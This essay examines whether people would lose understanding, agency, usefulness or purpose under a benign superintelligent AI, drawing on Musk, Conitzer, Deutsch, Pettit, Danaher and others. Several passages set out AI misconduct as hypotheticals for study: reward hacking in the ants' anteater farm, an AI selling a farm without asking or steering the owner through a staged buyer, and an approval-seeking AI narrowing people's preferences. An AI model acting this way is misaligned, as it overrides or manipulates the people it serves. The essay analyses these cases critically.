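# Human agency and purpose if advanced AI is benign

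## What is the claim, and what does a benign AI scenario assume?

Most debate about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) concerns harm, whether from AI itself or from people who use it against each other. A smaller debate assumes that AI becomes superintelligent, meaning that it far exceeds the best humans in almost every kind of thinking, and that it never attacks, oppresses or neglects anyone. Some people argue that humans would still end up as comfortable bystanders, because they could not follow, direct or add to what the AI did. Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, has called such a future a benign AI scenario, and his version of the argument is the best known.

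### The house cat

Musk made the argument in early June 2016 at the Code Conference, a meeting of technology executives in California. He warned the audience that "not all AI futures are benign", a line Leaf (2017) quotes in *Elon Musk Fears A.I*, but he compared people to house cats when describing a benign future. The Journal's *Tech billionaire believes robots will reduce us* reports him saying that with any rate of progress in AI, people "will be left behind by a lot", so far below the AI in intelligence that they would be "a pet basically", like a house cat. Trusted Reviews' *Elon Musk's maddest predictions* words this slightly differently and adds the sentence "I don't love the idea of being a house cat." Both outlets present this as the good outcome, whereas Raw Story's *Elon Musk explains why we're already cyborgs* (2016) covered the same interview and made it sound more like a threat,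 with robots turning people into pets.

A harsher version of the idea is that people would be too dumb to take part. In these reports, Musk describes a gap in intelligence and doesn't mention stupidity. ScienceAlert wrote at the time of humans becoming the dumb "house pets" of AI, but "dumb" was the reporter's word. The difference matters a little because, on Musk's account, human minds stay as they are while AI becomes far more intelligent.

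His answer in 2016 was a "neural lace", a brain implant that would add a digital layer to the mind. The implant seems to have struck the audience more than the cat did. One attendee, Adam Burrows, told Reuters that it raised the question "are we human anymore if we are part computer?" Fortune ran the Reuters report as *Tech CEOs Declare This the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2016).

Musk founded Neuralink the same year to build such implants. The company develops brain-computer interfaces (BCIs), which read signals from the brain, or send signals to it, to connect it with a computer. Presenting its work at the California Academy of Sciences in San Francisco in July 2019, he put the claim this way, according to Verdict: "Even in a benign AI scenario, we will be left behind." He added that with a fast enough link between brain and machine, people could "go along for the ride" and would have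 the option of merging with AI. Axios' *Elon Musk's plan to merge with AI* quotes him as saying the company's final purpose is "to secure humanity's future as a civilization relative to AI".

Musk also gives another reason for merging with machines, which is easy to confuse with his argument about being left behind. Axios' *Elon Musk* reports that he told the television programme "Axios on HBO" that humans must merge with machines to overcome the "existential threat" of AI. That reason assumes AI is dangerous, whereas the argument about being left behind would still apply if AI were made completely safe.

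Verdict put the 2019 version of the claim to two professors of artificial intelligence, and neither accepted it. Toby Walsh, of the University of New South Wales, thought people should play to strengths that machines lack "now and perhaps always", such as social intelligence, creativity and adaptability. Noel Sharkey replied that AI is a tool and that humans decide how to use it. Walsh doubts that AI will surpass people at nearly everything, so his objection no longer applies if one grants the benign scenario for the sake of argument. Sharkey's could still apply, because a tool can outperform its user by any margin and remain a tool. A large part of the dispute is whether something vastly more intelligent than its users could remain a tool.

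### Musk's position in 2026

By 2026 Musk had stopped expecting people to stay in charge. In July he told *The Economist* that AI might exceed the sum of human intelligence in about five years, and that human control in ten years' time was "unlikely". The Indian Express' *Elon Musk says AI could surpass human intelligence in 5 years* reports that he compared the relationship to the one between humans and chimpanzees. In another interview he said that if AI keeps growing after it overtakes humanity, human minds will make up less than 1% of all intelligence, and that he found it difficult to imagine that 1% running the rest. In a conversation with the biographer Walter Isaacson, broadcast on 20 October, he put the ratio of AI to human intelligence at a million to one. He concluded, "So I hope the AI is nice to us," as quoted in Semana's *Elon Musk propone cambiar las historias sobre inteligencia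 artificial*.

Musk's proposed remedy has changed along with his forecast. In 2019, going along for the ride meant joining the AI through an implant. The Indian Express gives his 2026 philosophy as "Let's enjoy the ride", which casts people as passengers. He still hopes to influence AI at the start, by shaping what it cares about. According to HK01's *馬斯克料超級AI難受控 智慧達人類百萬倍 如黑猩猩難指揮人類*, he wants AI to seek truth and be curious because he thinks a curious AI would rather see humanity continue than not. The article also says he builds AI himself because he cannot stop others from building it.

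Critics find this muddled. Landymore (2026), in *Elon Musk Just Said Something About AI That's Literally Incomprehensible*, relays a report that Musk told staff at Cursor, a company SpaceX had just bought, that AI would inevitably escape human control and that his firm must therefore build it first. Landymore asks why it matters who builds it if nobody can control it. The Isaacson interview contains a partial answer, which is that someone can influence an AI's character without being able to steer it afterwards, as parents do with children. But this only works if Musk knows how to give an AI the character he wants, and thezvi, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, judges him "more confused than ever" about that.

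Musk had long warned that humanity might turn out to be the "biological bootloader" for machine intelligence. A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) reports that he now allows that human success could consist in spreading superintelligence beyond Earth, which would place humanity's importance in the past.

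None of this is much evidence about what will happen. Musk sells both AI and brain implants, and he has been wrong before. In the 2016 interview, according to Trusted Reviews, he also called autonomous driving "a basically solved problem" and said complete autonomy was less than two years away. His comparisons with animals deserve some suspicion too, because they keep changing. Kara Swisher, who interviewed him in 2016, later reminded him that he had moved from house cats to anthills, which he said only a jerk kicks over but which may lie in the path of a highway (apicciano's blog post *Elon Musk Podcast* reproduces the exchange). He later switched to chimpanzees. Of the three, only the house cat, whose owner feeds it and takes it to the vet, lives in anything like a benign scenario. Ants in the path of a road have nobody to look after them, and people mostly leave chimpanzees in a forest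 alone, which is how Musk expects AI to treat people, according to HK01. No cat, ant or chimpanzee built human beings or had any say in what they would want, whereas people are building AI and do have some say in what it will want, at least for now.

### What the scenario assumes

A benign AI scenario is a future in which AI far exceeds human ability and neither attacks, oppresses nor neglects people. It takes three things for granted:

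1. AI surpasses people at nearly everything, including the research, planning and judgement by which they now run their affairs.
2. The AI is aligned, meaning that its aims and behaviour match what the people it serves intend or value.
3. People live well materially, whether or not they work.

The ability assumption is not yet true, but it looks much less remote than it did a year ago. METR, a research group, rates AI systems by the length of the tasks they complete half the time, measured by how long those tasks take skilled humans. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), it put GPT-4, a model from March 2023, at three and a half minutes. By May 2026 its tracker put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and METR does not consider its tasks reliable for measuring beyond 16 hours. On ARC-AGI-3, a test whose environments humans solve in full, the best score recorded by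 the ARC Prize Foundation on its standard set-up rose from about 0.5% in March 2026 to 62.7% in September. Anthropic, which makes Claude, reported in September that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February, although Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings and people still supervise the work. AI agents still struggle with open-ended research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results.

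Defining alignment as doing what people "intend or value" covers two kinds of AI. An AI that does what people intend needs someone to give it instructions, while one that acts on what people value can act without being asked. The bystander claim is much more plausible for the second kind. The definition also doesn't specify who "the people it serves" are, so an AI might faithfully serve a handful of owners while everyone else is a bystander. Musk's hope that AI will be "nice to us" is weaker than either kind of alignment, because it concerns only how the AI will happen to behave.

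Musk told *The Economist* that the most likely outcome is an age in which "anyone can have anything they can think of", and elsewhere he has promised a "universal high income". The only figure HK01 reports from his interview with Isaacson is more modest. He expects digital superintelligence to raise the world's output of goods and services by 20 to 30%, with further growth once robots and space infrastructure contribute. An increase of that size would not make everyone rich, and even a much larger one would not determine how the gains are shared. The benign scenario therefore rests on an assumption about distribution at least as much as production.

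All three are assumptions, made in order to see what would follow if they were true. Musk is not certain of them either. IBTimes UK's *'Humans Won't Be in Charge in 10 Years'* reports that he still puts the chance of catastrophe at 10 to 20%.

### Four claims in one

The remark about the cat asserts a gap in intelligence. The conclusion that people would be bystanders goes further, and it conflates at least four claims. It may mean that people could not understand what the AI was doing, or that they would lack agency, the ability to form aims and to affect what happens by acting on them. It may also mean that nobody would need them, in the sense that no result would be worse, or fail to come about, without their contribution. Or it may mean that they would have no purpose, nothing they saw reason to pursue.

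Two medical cases show that a person can lack one of these and still have the others. In the first, a woman with a failing heart valve lacks only an understanding of the operation that will replace it. She decides whether to have it, her recovery depends on exercises that nobody can do for her, and she wants to be well enough to finish the boat she is building. In the second, a girl of fifteen has no say, because her parents and doctors have decided, without asking her, that she will give bone marrow to her brother. She may still understand the procedure fully, he may die without her help, and saving him may matter to her more than anything.

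A retired eye surgeon having her own cataract removed understands every step, can refuse or stop the operation, and has plenty to do with her sight afterwards, but her skill adds nothing to the operation. The colleague who operates on her may understand everything, make every decision, and be the only person in the county who can do the job, yet still wonder what any of it is for.

Real complaints can be sorted in the same way. Noland Arbaugh, paralysed from the neck down after an accident in 2016, became the first person to receive a Neuralink implant in January 2024. "I just draw in resources," he says of his condition in Vance's *The Merge*, a feature for LIFE magazine, "and give nothing out." He is complaining about not being needed. The implant offered him two things that didn't require him to understand the electronics. One was a plain kind of agency, such as moving a cursor, sending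 messages and playing chess by thought. The other was a purpose, since what doctors and engineers learned from him might one day help other people with severe disabilities.

The four losses are logically separate, though one may well lead to another. A patient who cannot understand her treatment has less basis for choosing it, and a person whom nobody needs may struggle to say what his purpose is. The bystander claim depends on links like these, and each link needs an argument beyond the premise that AI is more intelligent than people.

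### Three kinds of remedy

People who imagine a good outcome from advanced AI tend to picture one of four scenarios: AI remains a helper that does what people ask, AI acts on its own and does what it judges best, human brains improve enough to keep up, or nobody builds AI that powerful. The bystander claim is strongest in the second scenario, however kind the AI is. Each of the other three suggests a way people might avoid becoming bystanders.

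Augmentation would raise human mental ability through implants, genetics, drugs or copying minds into computers, until people could follow what AI does and contribute to it. Keeping human authority over goals would leave people to decide what AI is for while it does the work, but that authority would mean less as people lost track of what AI was doing and why. Holding AI back would limit or delay it so that human effort still made a difference. Musk now thinks this is impossible.

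## Could people understand and instruct an AI far more capable than they are?

Keeping human authority over goals assumes that people can give an AI useful instructions. Even if the AI were perfectly willing, they might not know what to ask for. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University and Oxford, argues that they probably wouldn't know if AI rose as far above people as people are above ants. He grants most of what the benign scenario requires, including that engineers know how to make the AI follow instructions and that it does follow them. He worries that the AI would have options that nobody had imagined and that human concepts would fit badly.

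### Conitzer's ants

Nobody can give an example of an option people cannot conceive of, so Conitzer imagines ants that have somehow got humans to serve them. The humans must do what the ants want, as the ants understand it, to match how researchers usually think about aligning AI with people. He writes seven short "memoirs" by these humans, who have different instructions in each.

In the first case, the humans have fixed tasks. They build bridges for the colony and spear anteaters, but they never study disease, so they are no help when one sweeps through the colonies. In the next, the humans get their satisfaction from killing anteaters, so they breed them on vast farms and drop them beside the colonies to spear. Both problems can arise without a large gap in intelligence. A modest assistant with a fixed list of tasks is also useless outside the list, and AI researchers already use the term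 "reward hacking" for systems that earn a reward in ways their designers didn't intend. But because the gap here is large, the ants could not have foreseen an anteater farm, and nobody could explain one to them afterwards.

In three further memoirs, the humans study the world freely and learn that a fungus is killing the ants, yet they still fail to save them. In the first, they may only carry on with their old tasks. In the second, they may only pass on information, and they can tell the ants where food is but cannot explain infection. In the third, they may act on what they know but only in ways an ant would recognise, so they steer infected ants away from the colony and never develop an antifungal. Such rules would guard against anything like the anteater farm, but they would also prevent most of the help the humans could give. That loss is due almost entirely to the size of the gap between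 humans and ants. People who have never heard of germs can learn about them, or decide to trust someone who has, and then relax the rule, but ants cannot.

The remaining two memoirs give the humans much more freedom. In one, they fill Mars and other planets with laboratories for the defence of the ants, but they must treat the ant hill as sacred. The ants therefore never leave Earth, though they might have liked to spread if that required only a slightly different hill. In the other, a Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences tries to work out what ants would want if they understood what humans understand. It decides that some ants would like to travel at close to the speed of light, so that they age slowly and can watch other colonies develop. Conitzer doubts that the council's question has an answer, since ants that understood physics would be very different from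 actual ants. Both cases depend heavily on the gap between humans and ants. If it were smaller, the council could ask the ants what they wanted, and the ants could revise their rule about hills after learning about other planets.

Conitzer acknowledges this dependence. He considers a more modest superintelligence, one that understands every subject about as well as a very talented person could, at best, understand a single subject after a lifetime of study. People could then "still usefully weigh in on decisions". He doubts that AI would stop there, partly because humans appeared so recently that they are unlikely to be near the limit of possible intelligence. He also suggests that quantum physics may be near the limit of what people can comprehend, since a century of work has brought little progress towards an intuitive grasp of it.

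The analogy leaves out the human advantage of language. A person can say "warn us before you do anything irreversible" or "protect us from diseases we know nothing about", and the second instruction covers antifungals without mentioning them. People also understand Conitzer's example of travelling near the speed of light well enough to say whether they would like it. General instructions could still fail, though. Conitzer mentions in a footnote that people may care what happens to ghosts, which puts an AI that knows there are no ghosts in a difficult position. Some ordinary words might turn out to have a similar problem. "Death", for example, is already hard to apply to someone whose mind has been copied into a computer. Such problems would make instruction unreliable in strange cases, but it would be hopeless everywhere only if the gap between people and the AI were as wide as the one between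 ants and people.

### Universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch denies that any such gap could exist between humans and a more capable mind. Ross Dawson's *The most dangerous idea ever is that humans will be vastly transcended* quotes the central passage from Deutsch's book *The Beginning of Infinity*. In it, Deutsch responds to the astrophysicist Martin Rees, who had speculated that human brains may be unable to understand parts of reality, just as a chimpanzee cannot understand quantum theory.

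Deutsch argues that people are "universal explainers", able to understand anything that can be explained. Human brains, he holds, can already carry out any computation that any other computer can, given enough speed and memory. Computers can supply both, as pencil and paper have done for centuries. In his view, claiming that some things would remain beyond people however much help they had amounts to claiming that the world is not explicable, which he calls "tantamount to an appeal to the supernatural". If he is right, ants and chimpanzees are the wrong comparison, because they fall short of a threshold that people have already crossed.

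The weak point in Deutsch's argument is the step from computing to understanding. A clerk with enough paper and time could work through every calculation an AI makes without knowing what any of it was about. An explanation could also be out of reach without being supernatural, if it were very long and had too many parts that matter at once for one mind to hold together. Deutsch would treat that as a shortage of memory and have a computer store the explanation, but this leaves open whether the person understands it. Conitzer cannot see how anyone could be confident that nothing important is beyond human learning.

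Neither man can prove his case, but it may not matter much to the bystander claim who is right. Deutsch sets no limit on how long people might take to understand an explanation, and one they master in two hundred years would not help them direct an AI that acts on it today.

### How much a person can read

A person who reads 250 words a minute can read 120,000 words in an eight-hour day. If an organisation ran 30,000 AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) and each wrote 100,000 words a day, the organisation would need 25,000 full-time readers to read it all.

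Both numbers for the agents are assumptions, but they look modest compared with a real case. In September 2026 OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, set its agents to work on a famous mathematical problem about how fluids flow. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the group that solved it involved roughly 10,000 agents at a time, and the solution took 88 hours, 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion tokens, the fragments of text that language models produce. If a token is worth three-quarters of a word, a common rule of thumb for English, that is nearly 100 billion words. Reading all of it as it was produced would have taken about 220,000 people reading eight hours a day, and one person reading at the same rate would need more than 2,200 years.

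Nobody has to read everything. The head of a company with 25,000 employees doesn't read all their emails. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reports that the final proof was only 166 pages long. At 500 words a page, a person could read it in less than a day. Mathematicians were still trying to understand it two weeks after it came out, so reading speed was not what held them up.

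The agents write too much for people to supervise them by reading it all. People would have to depend on summaries, which only an AI could write at this scale. Deutsch is right that a machine can make up for a person's lack of time and memory, but the machine then also selects what the person sees.

### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

Some evidence suggests that experts can learn from a system that has surpassed them. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (PNAS, 2025), Schut and colleagues tried to teach chess grandmasters ideas that human players did not already have. They drew the ideas from AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself and plays far better than any person. The researchers searched its neural network for patterns of activity that corresponded to strategic concepts. They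 kept a concept only if records of human play did not account for it and another AI could learn it from examples.

Four leading grandmasters first tried to find the best move in positions chosen to illustrate the concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions and tried new positions. All four chose AlphaZero's move more often after studying its solutions than before.

Practice may account for part of the gain, since there were only four players and no untaught group for comparison. The players were also among the best in the world, and they already played the same game as AlphaZero, by the same rules. The most important limitation is that the researchers had excluded concepts that another AI could not learn from examples. The result therefore shows that people can learn some of AlphaZero's knowledge, but it doesn't show how much is beyond them.

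### Proofs that are checked but not understood

Mathematics provides a harder test. The Navier–Stokes equations, which engineers use every day, describe how fluids flow. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for settling whether a flow that starts smoothly can break down, with its speed growing without limit in a finite time. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that its agents had found such a breakdown. It published the proof as a manuscript and as code in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

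The code compiled, and Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University told NPR that mathematicians therefore seem to agree that the proof is correct. But he also said that "as of today, the paper doesn't teach us much," and complained that it doesn't separate the important parts from the routine ones or explain how the ideas connect. James Maynard of Oxford had found it "very difficult to really extract any human understanding" from it. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University called it terribly written, but he isn't neutral. He had been working towards the same problem and suspects OpenAI of knowing more about his approach than it admits. OpenAI denies using his work.

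A computer check can establish that a theorem is true, but understanding the theorem means knowing why it is true and what else the method might be good for. The practical value often comes from that understanding. Buckmaster hopes that deeper insight into the equations will lead to better models of turbulence and aircraft lift, and merely knowing that a breakdown exists does little to improve either.

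Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, signed a declaration arguing that solving problems is only "a tool and proxy" for understanding (Tao, 2026, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*). Solving a famous problem used to be a good proxy because nobody could do it without new insight. Other mathematicians then spent years simplifying the solution until students could learn it from a textbook. AI can now produce the solution without anyone gaining the insight.

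In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, points out that mathematicians already routinely use theorems they haven't fully understood. One example is the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of mathematical symmetry. Its proof runs to tens of thousands of pages, and no human had fully understood it when the company Axiom Math turned it into computer-checked form, as Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reported in November 2026. Axiom found 96 errors in 47 of the published papers, all minor and correctable, so mathematicians had been right to rely on the theorem even though none of them understood the whole proof. But different people had understood different parts of the proof, and so far nobody can say even that about much of what OpenAI has released.

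On 6 October OpenAI released 722 more manuscripts on 372 problems. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University wrote that a human who had produced one of the results, on the Riemann hypothesis, would get "an instant Fields Medal", according to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*. However, only about a third of the results came with formal proofs. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because a sign error had ruined an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on (Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who looked up the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have put it "straight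 into the bin". So people had neither checked nor understood some of these manuscripts.

These are early reactions. Human proofs also take years to absorb, and much of the trouble seems to be bad writing, which a later AI might avoid. The faster pace seems more likely to last. Quanta Magazine reports that Anthropic's agents took 11 days in September to put the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into computer-checked form, and that by November the company could do it in 30 hours. Nobody has reported a similar speed-up in mathematicians' learning.

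The Navier–Stokes case also shows what people can do without following the reasoning. Lean can't check whether a formal statement expresses what somebody wanted to know, so a person still has to read the statement. Here the statement concerns a fluid with a smooth outside force acting on it, which the official wording of the prize problem allows. A mathematician can see this without reading the 166 pages, and can also see that the statement leaves open what happens without a force. People posed a question they understood and used a mechanical check to verify an answer they couldn't follow. That is a workable way to instruct a more capable system, but most human goals, such as a better health service, can't be written in Lean.

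### What "superhuman" leaves out

Proving theorems is a small part of what people do. In *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*, the philosopher Vallor (2024) objects to the word "superhuman" for this reason. She describes asking the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio how a system without empathy, moral intelligence or conscious self-reflection could become superhuman merely by solving problems faster. She thinks that using the word means measuring people by speed and accuracy, which hides what they care about most in being human.

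Part of her case rested on the limits of 2024's AI products, which AI has since surpassed. The rest doesn't depend on how well AI performs, because a system could get the top score on every test and still feel nothing. That possibility doesn't help a mathematician who cannot follow a proof, but it could matter when people instruct an AI. Conitzer considers a superintelligence that doesn't know what it is like to be human, much as a scientist who has lived in a black-and-white room doesn't know what it is like to see red. People would then know something the AI needed, even if they understood little of its work. The AI might not keep needing them, since Conitzer allows that people could perhaps supply enough of this knowledge at the start.

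Understanding what an AI has found might occupy people for a long time. Writers in Nautilus imagine an alien species landing on Earth with the answers to every question scientists hope to settle. Scientists would have to learn to communicate with it and then learn what it knows, which might take generations. Believing that God already had the answers didn't discourage early Western scientists. The Fields medallists make a stronger claim, that AI's ideas "would never become fully alive" without mathematicians willing to develop them.

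This is a good reason to think that scientists would have plenty to do, but a weaker reason to think that anyone would need them to do it. If an AI can use its own theorem to design a better aircraft, the aircraft will fly just as well even if no human has worked out why. And if AI becomes good at teaching, deciphering its results will become ordinary study, which many people enjoy but is different from discovery.

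### How much understanding taking part requires

In *The bittersweet desire for intelligence*, Kim, a professor at the South Korean university KAIST, fears that people would become "pets receiving conclusions". He remarks that nobody needs to explain a vet's prescription to a dog. He thinks the decisive change will come when people can no longer judge whether an AI's recommendations make sense.

By that standard most patients are already in the dog's position, since few can judge a prescription from the chemistry. But they can judge the doctor. They can ask what the drug is for and what it may do to them, get a second opinion, refuse the drug, and notice whether they get better. They also rely on other doctors, who understand the chemistry and can strike off a bad practitioner. A superintelligence would remove that last safeguard, because no human could follow its work well enough to vouch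 for it. People would have to rely on mechanical checks where these exist, on other AI systems, which might share the same mistakes, or on results. Judging by results works well for a weather forecaster, who is right or wrong every day, but poorly for a decision that people can make only once, such as a permanent change to the climate.

How much people need to understand therefore depends on what they want to do. To add to an AI's work, they need to follow at least part of it, and evidence from chess and mathematics suggests that only a few experts could, some way behind. Someone choosing among the things an AI offers needs to understand much less, only what each option would change in her life, what she would give up and whether she could go back. To instruct an AI, she also needs to notice when it has answered a different question from the one she meant to ask. Conitzer's ants could not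 do this, because they can lose workers to anteaters every day and still have no way to learn that there is a farm. People in the ants' position could at least ask why the anteaters kept coming, and an honest AI could tell them.

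## Do people lose agency when an AI could decide better?

Suppose a man inherits his father's farm and cannot decide whether to sell it. His AI correctly predicts that he will be happier in ten years if he sells. It could tell him so and then do whatever he says. It could sell the farm without asking him. Or it could leave the decision to him but arrange for a likeable buyer to call on the morning a large repair bill arrives, so that he decides to sell.

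Whether he loses agency in these cases depends on what agency requires. If it requires influence over outcomes, he has it as long as what happens to the farm depends on what he does. An AI that sells without asking removes that influence, but one that carries out his instructions doesn't, however much better its judgement is. If agency requires authorship, the decision must also come from his own values and reasoning, so the well-timed buyer is a problem even though he signs the contract himself. Political philosophers have developed a further requirement, non-domination, which means that nobody has unchecked power to interfere with him, whether or not they use it. By that standard, he may be unfree even under the AI that does whatever he says, if nothing prevents it from overruling him.

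None of these accounts implies that he loses agency merely because the AI would decide better. A good financial adviser would also make better financial decisions than most of her clients, but they remain in charge of their money.

### Influence in bits

Influence is the easiest of the three to measure. Computer scientists who study artificial agents use a quantity called empowerment, which is the maximum information, in bits, that a person's actions can carry about later states of the world:

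E = max I(A; S)

Here A is what the person does and S is the state of the world at some chosen later time. The mutual information, I(A; S), is how much someone who saw only S could learn about A. The maximum is over all the ways the person might choose among the available actions, including choosing at random.

If each action leads to one definite outcome, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different outcomes the person can bring about. Suppose the man can bring about eight by his own efforts, such as working the land, letting it to a neighbour or selling it to a developer. He has 3 bits of empowerment, because it takes three yes-or-no answers to single out one of eight outcomes. A guardian AI that sells to the best buyer whatever he does leaves him one reachable outcome, or 0 bits. A servant AI that delivers any of 32 outcomes on request gives him 5 bits. The guardian may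 be as intelligent as the servant and may even get him a better result, but it leaves him no influence over the outcome, while the servant gives him more than he started with.

An AI that usually complies falls in between. If it follows a yes-or-no request nine times in ten and does the opposite the tenth time, the request is worth about 0.53 bits instead of 1. If it complies only half the time, the request is worth nothing, because the outcome no longer depends on what was requested.

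Empowerment doesn't measure whether a person understands her options or how much they matter. A panel of 32 unlabelled buttons gives her 5 bits even if she has no idea what any of them does. Choosing among 32 shades of paint for a barn also counts as 5 bits, while deciding whether to keep the farm counts as 1. Manipulation doesn't change the result either, because the formula measures what she could do, not what she will do. If an AI talks her into pressing the same button every morning for the rest of her life, she still has 5 bits. The result also depends on which later time is chosen, since people might get their way every day and still have no effect on what their society is like in fifty years, which is one worry about gradual disempowerment. Finally, her score is the same whether an AI servant lacks the power to overrule her or has it but will never use it.

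### The kindly master

The philosopher Philip Pettit thinks freedom is about that last difference. Roman republicans held that a slave was unfree even under a kindly master who let him do as he pleased. In *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, Pettit (2024) explains that such a slave does as he pleases only because the master wants him to be able to. Pettit sees the same relationship today where an employer may fire staff at will, or where law or custom gives a husband powers his wife lacks. In his view, it makes no difference if the powerful person is benevolent, or even wishes not to have the power.

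Pettit compares this view with two others. Thomas Hobbes thought a person was unfree only if something prevented him from doing what he wanted. Isaiah Berlin pointed out that a prisoner could then free himself by learning to like prison. Berlin held that a person is free only if all his options are open, like a row of doors, including those he doesn't want to go through. Pettit imagines a doorkeeper who can shut any of the doors at will. Even if they all stay open, the person's choice depends on what the doorkeeper wants.

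These views differ sharply on whether people would be free under a benign AI. By Hobbes's standard, they are free if it gives them everything they want, even by changing what they want. By Berlin's, they are free as long as it closes off no options. By Pettit's, they are unfree if it could easily close off options, as a superintelligence could in most cases. Even if it respected every human decision, people would still be unfree by Pettit's standard if it did so purely out of goodwill, as they would be under a kindly master.

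For Pettit, only another agent can dominate someone. A mountain can limit where people go, but it has no will for them to depend on. If AI remains a tool, as Noel Sharkey maintained in his reply to Musk, the people and companies that control it could dominate others, but an AI that acts on its own could itself dominate people. Pettit also treats domination as a matter of degree, which depends partly on how much the powerful party would lose by interfering, and even on how congenial it would find interference. An AI that found interference repugnant would therefore dominate people less than one that merely had no reason to interfere at present, though people would still depend on its character staying the same.

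If a benign AI had the power over people that a master has over slaves, it would by assumption not lose its temper, sell them or expect flattery. They could still object to their standing. Pettit's test of a free person is whether he can look others in the eye without reason for fear or deference, and someone who lives well by permission would probably fail it. The philosopher Niko Kolodny has challenged the role that Pettit and his allies give non-domination in deciding what the law and the state should do. Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, responds by restating the Roman view that a slave is not free, however much latitude the master allows. *Against Agents as an Approach to Aligned Transformative AI*, an Effective Altruism Forum post that places a high value on autonomy, argues that creating even aligned superintelligent agents would probably amount to a kind of existential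 catastrophe. That is hard to accept if the only thing wrong is a power that nobody ever uses, though this objection is unusual in that the AI cannot answer it by behaving well.

### From moral agents to moral patients

Pettit's slave may spend all day making decisions, whereas the philosopher John Danaher worries that people will stop making them. In *The Rise of the Robots and the Crisis of Moral Patiency* (2019), he argues that automation will turn people from moral agents into moral patients. A moral agent can take in information, form goals and plans, act on them and take responsibility for their actions. A moral patient can be harmed or benefited, and others have duties towards it, but it "does not take ownership over the moral content of its own existence". Young children are closer to moral patients than to moral agents.

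Danaher compares agency to a muscle, which wastes away if it is never used. He doesn't claim that adults would lose their status as moral agents, and he accepts that losing one use for agency may do no harm. Driving, for example, calls for some moral agency because drivers have to show concern for others on the road. Self-driving cars would remove that need, but people could turn their attention to something more important. Danaher therefore has to show that AI threatens all the main outlets for agency at once.

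Danaher starts with paid work, through which people provide for their families, relieve suffering and develop virtues. If machines take most of the jobs, a basic income could replace the wages, but he considers that an "agency-denying solution" because people would receive the income without producing anything. They might use their free time to take part in politics, as the ancient Greeks thought citizens should, but governments increasingly rely on algorithms. Danaher imagines an official whose software recommends refusing someone welfare payments on suspicion of fraud. If the official doesn't understand the reasons and cannot second-guess the recommendation, he is little more than a "rubber stamp". That leaves private life, where people already use algorithms to find dates and devices to prompt them to exercise.

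The argument is most convincing about government. An official who ignores advice that is usually better than his own judgement may do real harm to the people he serves, so he has a good reason to defer as well as a temptation. The argument is less clear about work, because some people who live on inherited money exercise a great deal of agency without earning their income. It is weakest about private life, because two people introduced by an app still have to run their own marriage. Danaher himself sees a "sliver of hope" there. His pessimism rests on a prediction that people will hand over decisions they could have made themselves, even though the AI's ability doesn't force them to.

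Chan (2020), in *The rise of artificial intelligence and the crisis of moral passivity*, objects that Danaher also needs to defend his assumption that AI will be friendly or neutral and won't destroy people, but that assumption is already part of the benign scenario.

### An AI that does what people intend

People could also lose agency while making every decision themselves, if AI changed what they wanted. Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023) argue this in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*. They object that defining alignment by what people intend or approve of treats intentions as fixed, although people's surroundings shape their intentions, and AI would become a large part of those surroundings. An AI that aims at approval can get better at satisfying complicated people, or it can make people simpler and easier to predict. Mitelut and his co-authors expect it to simplify people,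 because that is easier.

Some think people might not notice losing agency. According to one theory in neuroscience, people feel in control when the brain's prediction of what an action will do matches what happens. That feeling is a reasonable sign that events went as expected, but it doesn't show where the person's goal came from.

Three small simulations illustrate the argument. In the first, a simulated person picks at random among four actions, which pay 1, 4, 10 or 100 points with probabilities of 100%, 25%, 10% and 1%, so each is worth one point on average. An AI watches and keeps a running estimate of each action's value. Over ten runs of 10,000 steps, it ranked the four actions highest 23%, 28%, 31% and 18% of the time, even though the person had no preference among them. The rankings varied because the AI's estimates of the riskier actions rose and fell with each win or loss.

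In the second simulation there is no AI, and the value the person places on each action drifts at random, much as tastes do. The person keeps choosing all four actions about equally often. The third simulation adds an AI that recommends whichever action it thinks the person values most, and each recommendation slightly raises the value the person places on that action. Each increase is only 1/200 the size of the random influences, but over 10,000 steps the person's choices narrow to a single action. An AI that knows only the person's original values slows the narrowing but doesn't prevent it.

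The nudges have such a large effect because they are consistent. Ten thousand of them add up to 50 full-sized pushes, while 10,000 random pushes mostly cancel out, typically leaving a net drift of about 100 pushes. A nudge too small to notice at any one step can therefore eventually rival everything else that shapes a person's tastes, especially if it always favours the option already ahead.

This is a useful warning about recommendation systems, but it isn't evidence that an aligned superintelligence would behave this way. The researchers wrote the nudge into the model, and their simulated person never gets bored, notices the pattern or wants variety for its own sake. When they limited how far the AI could shift the person's values, the options remained available. Three toy models cannot establish Mitelut and colleagues' further claim that intent-aligned AI will deplete agency "by design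 rather than accident".

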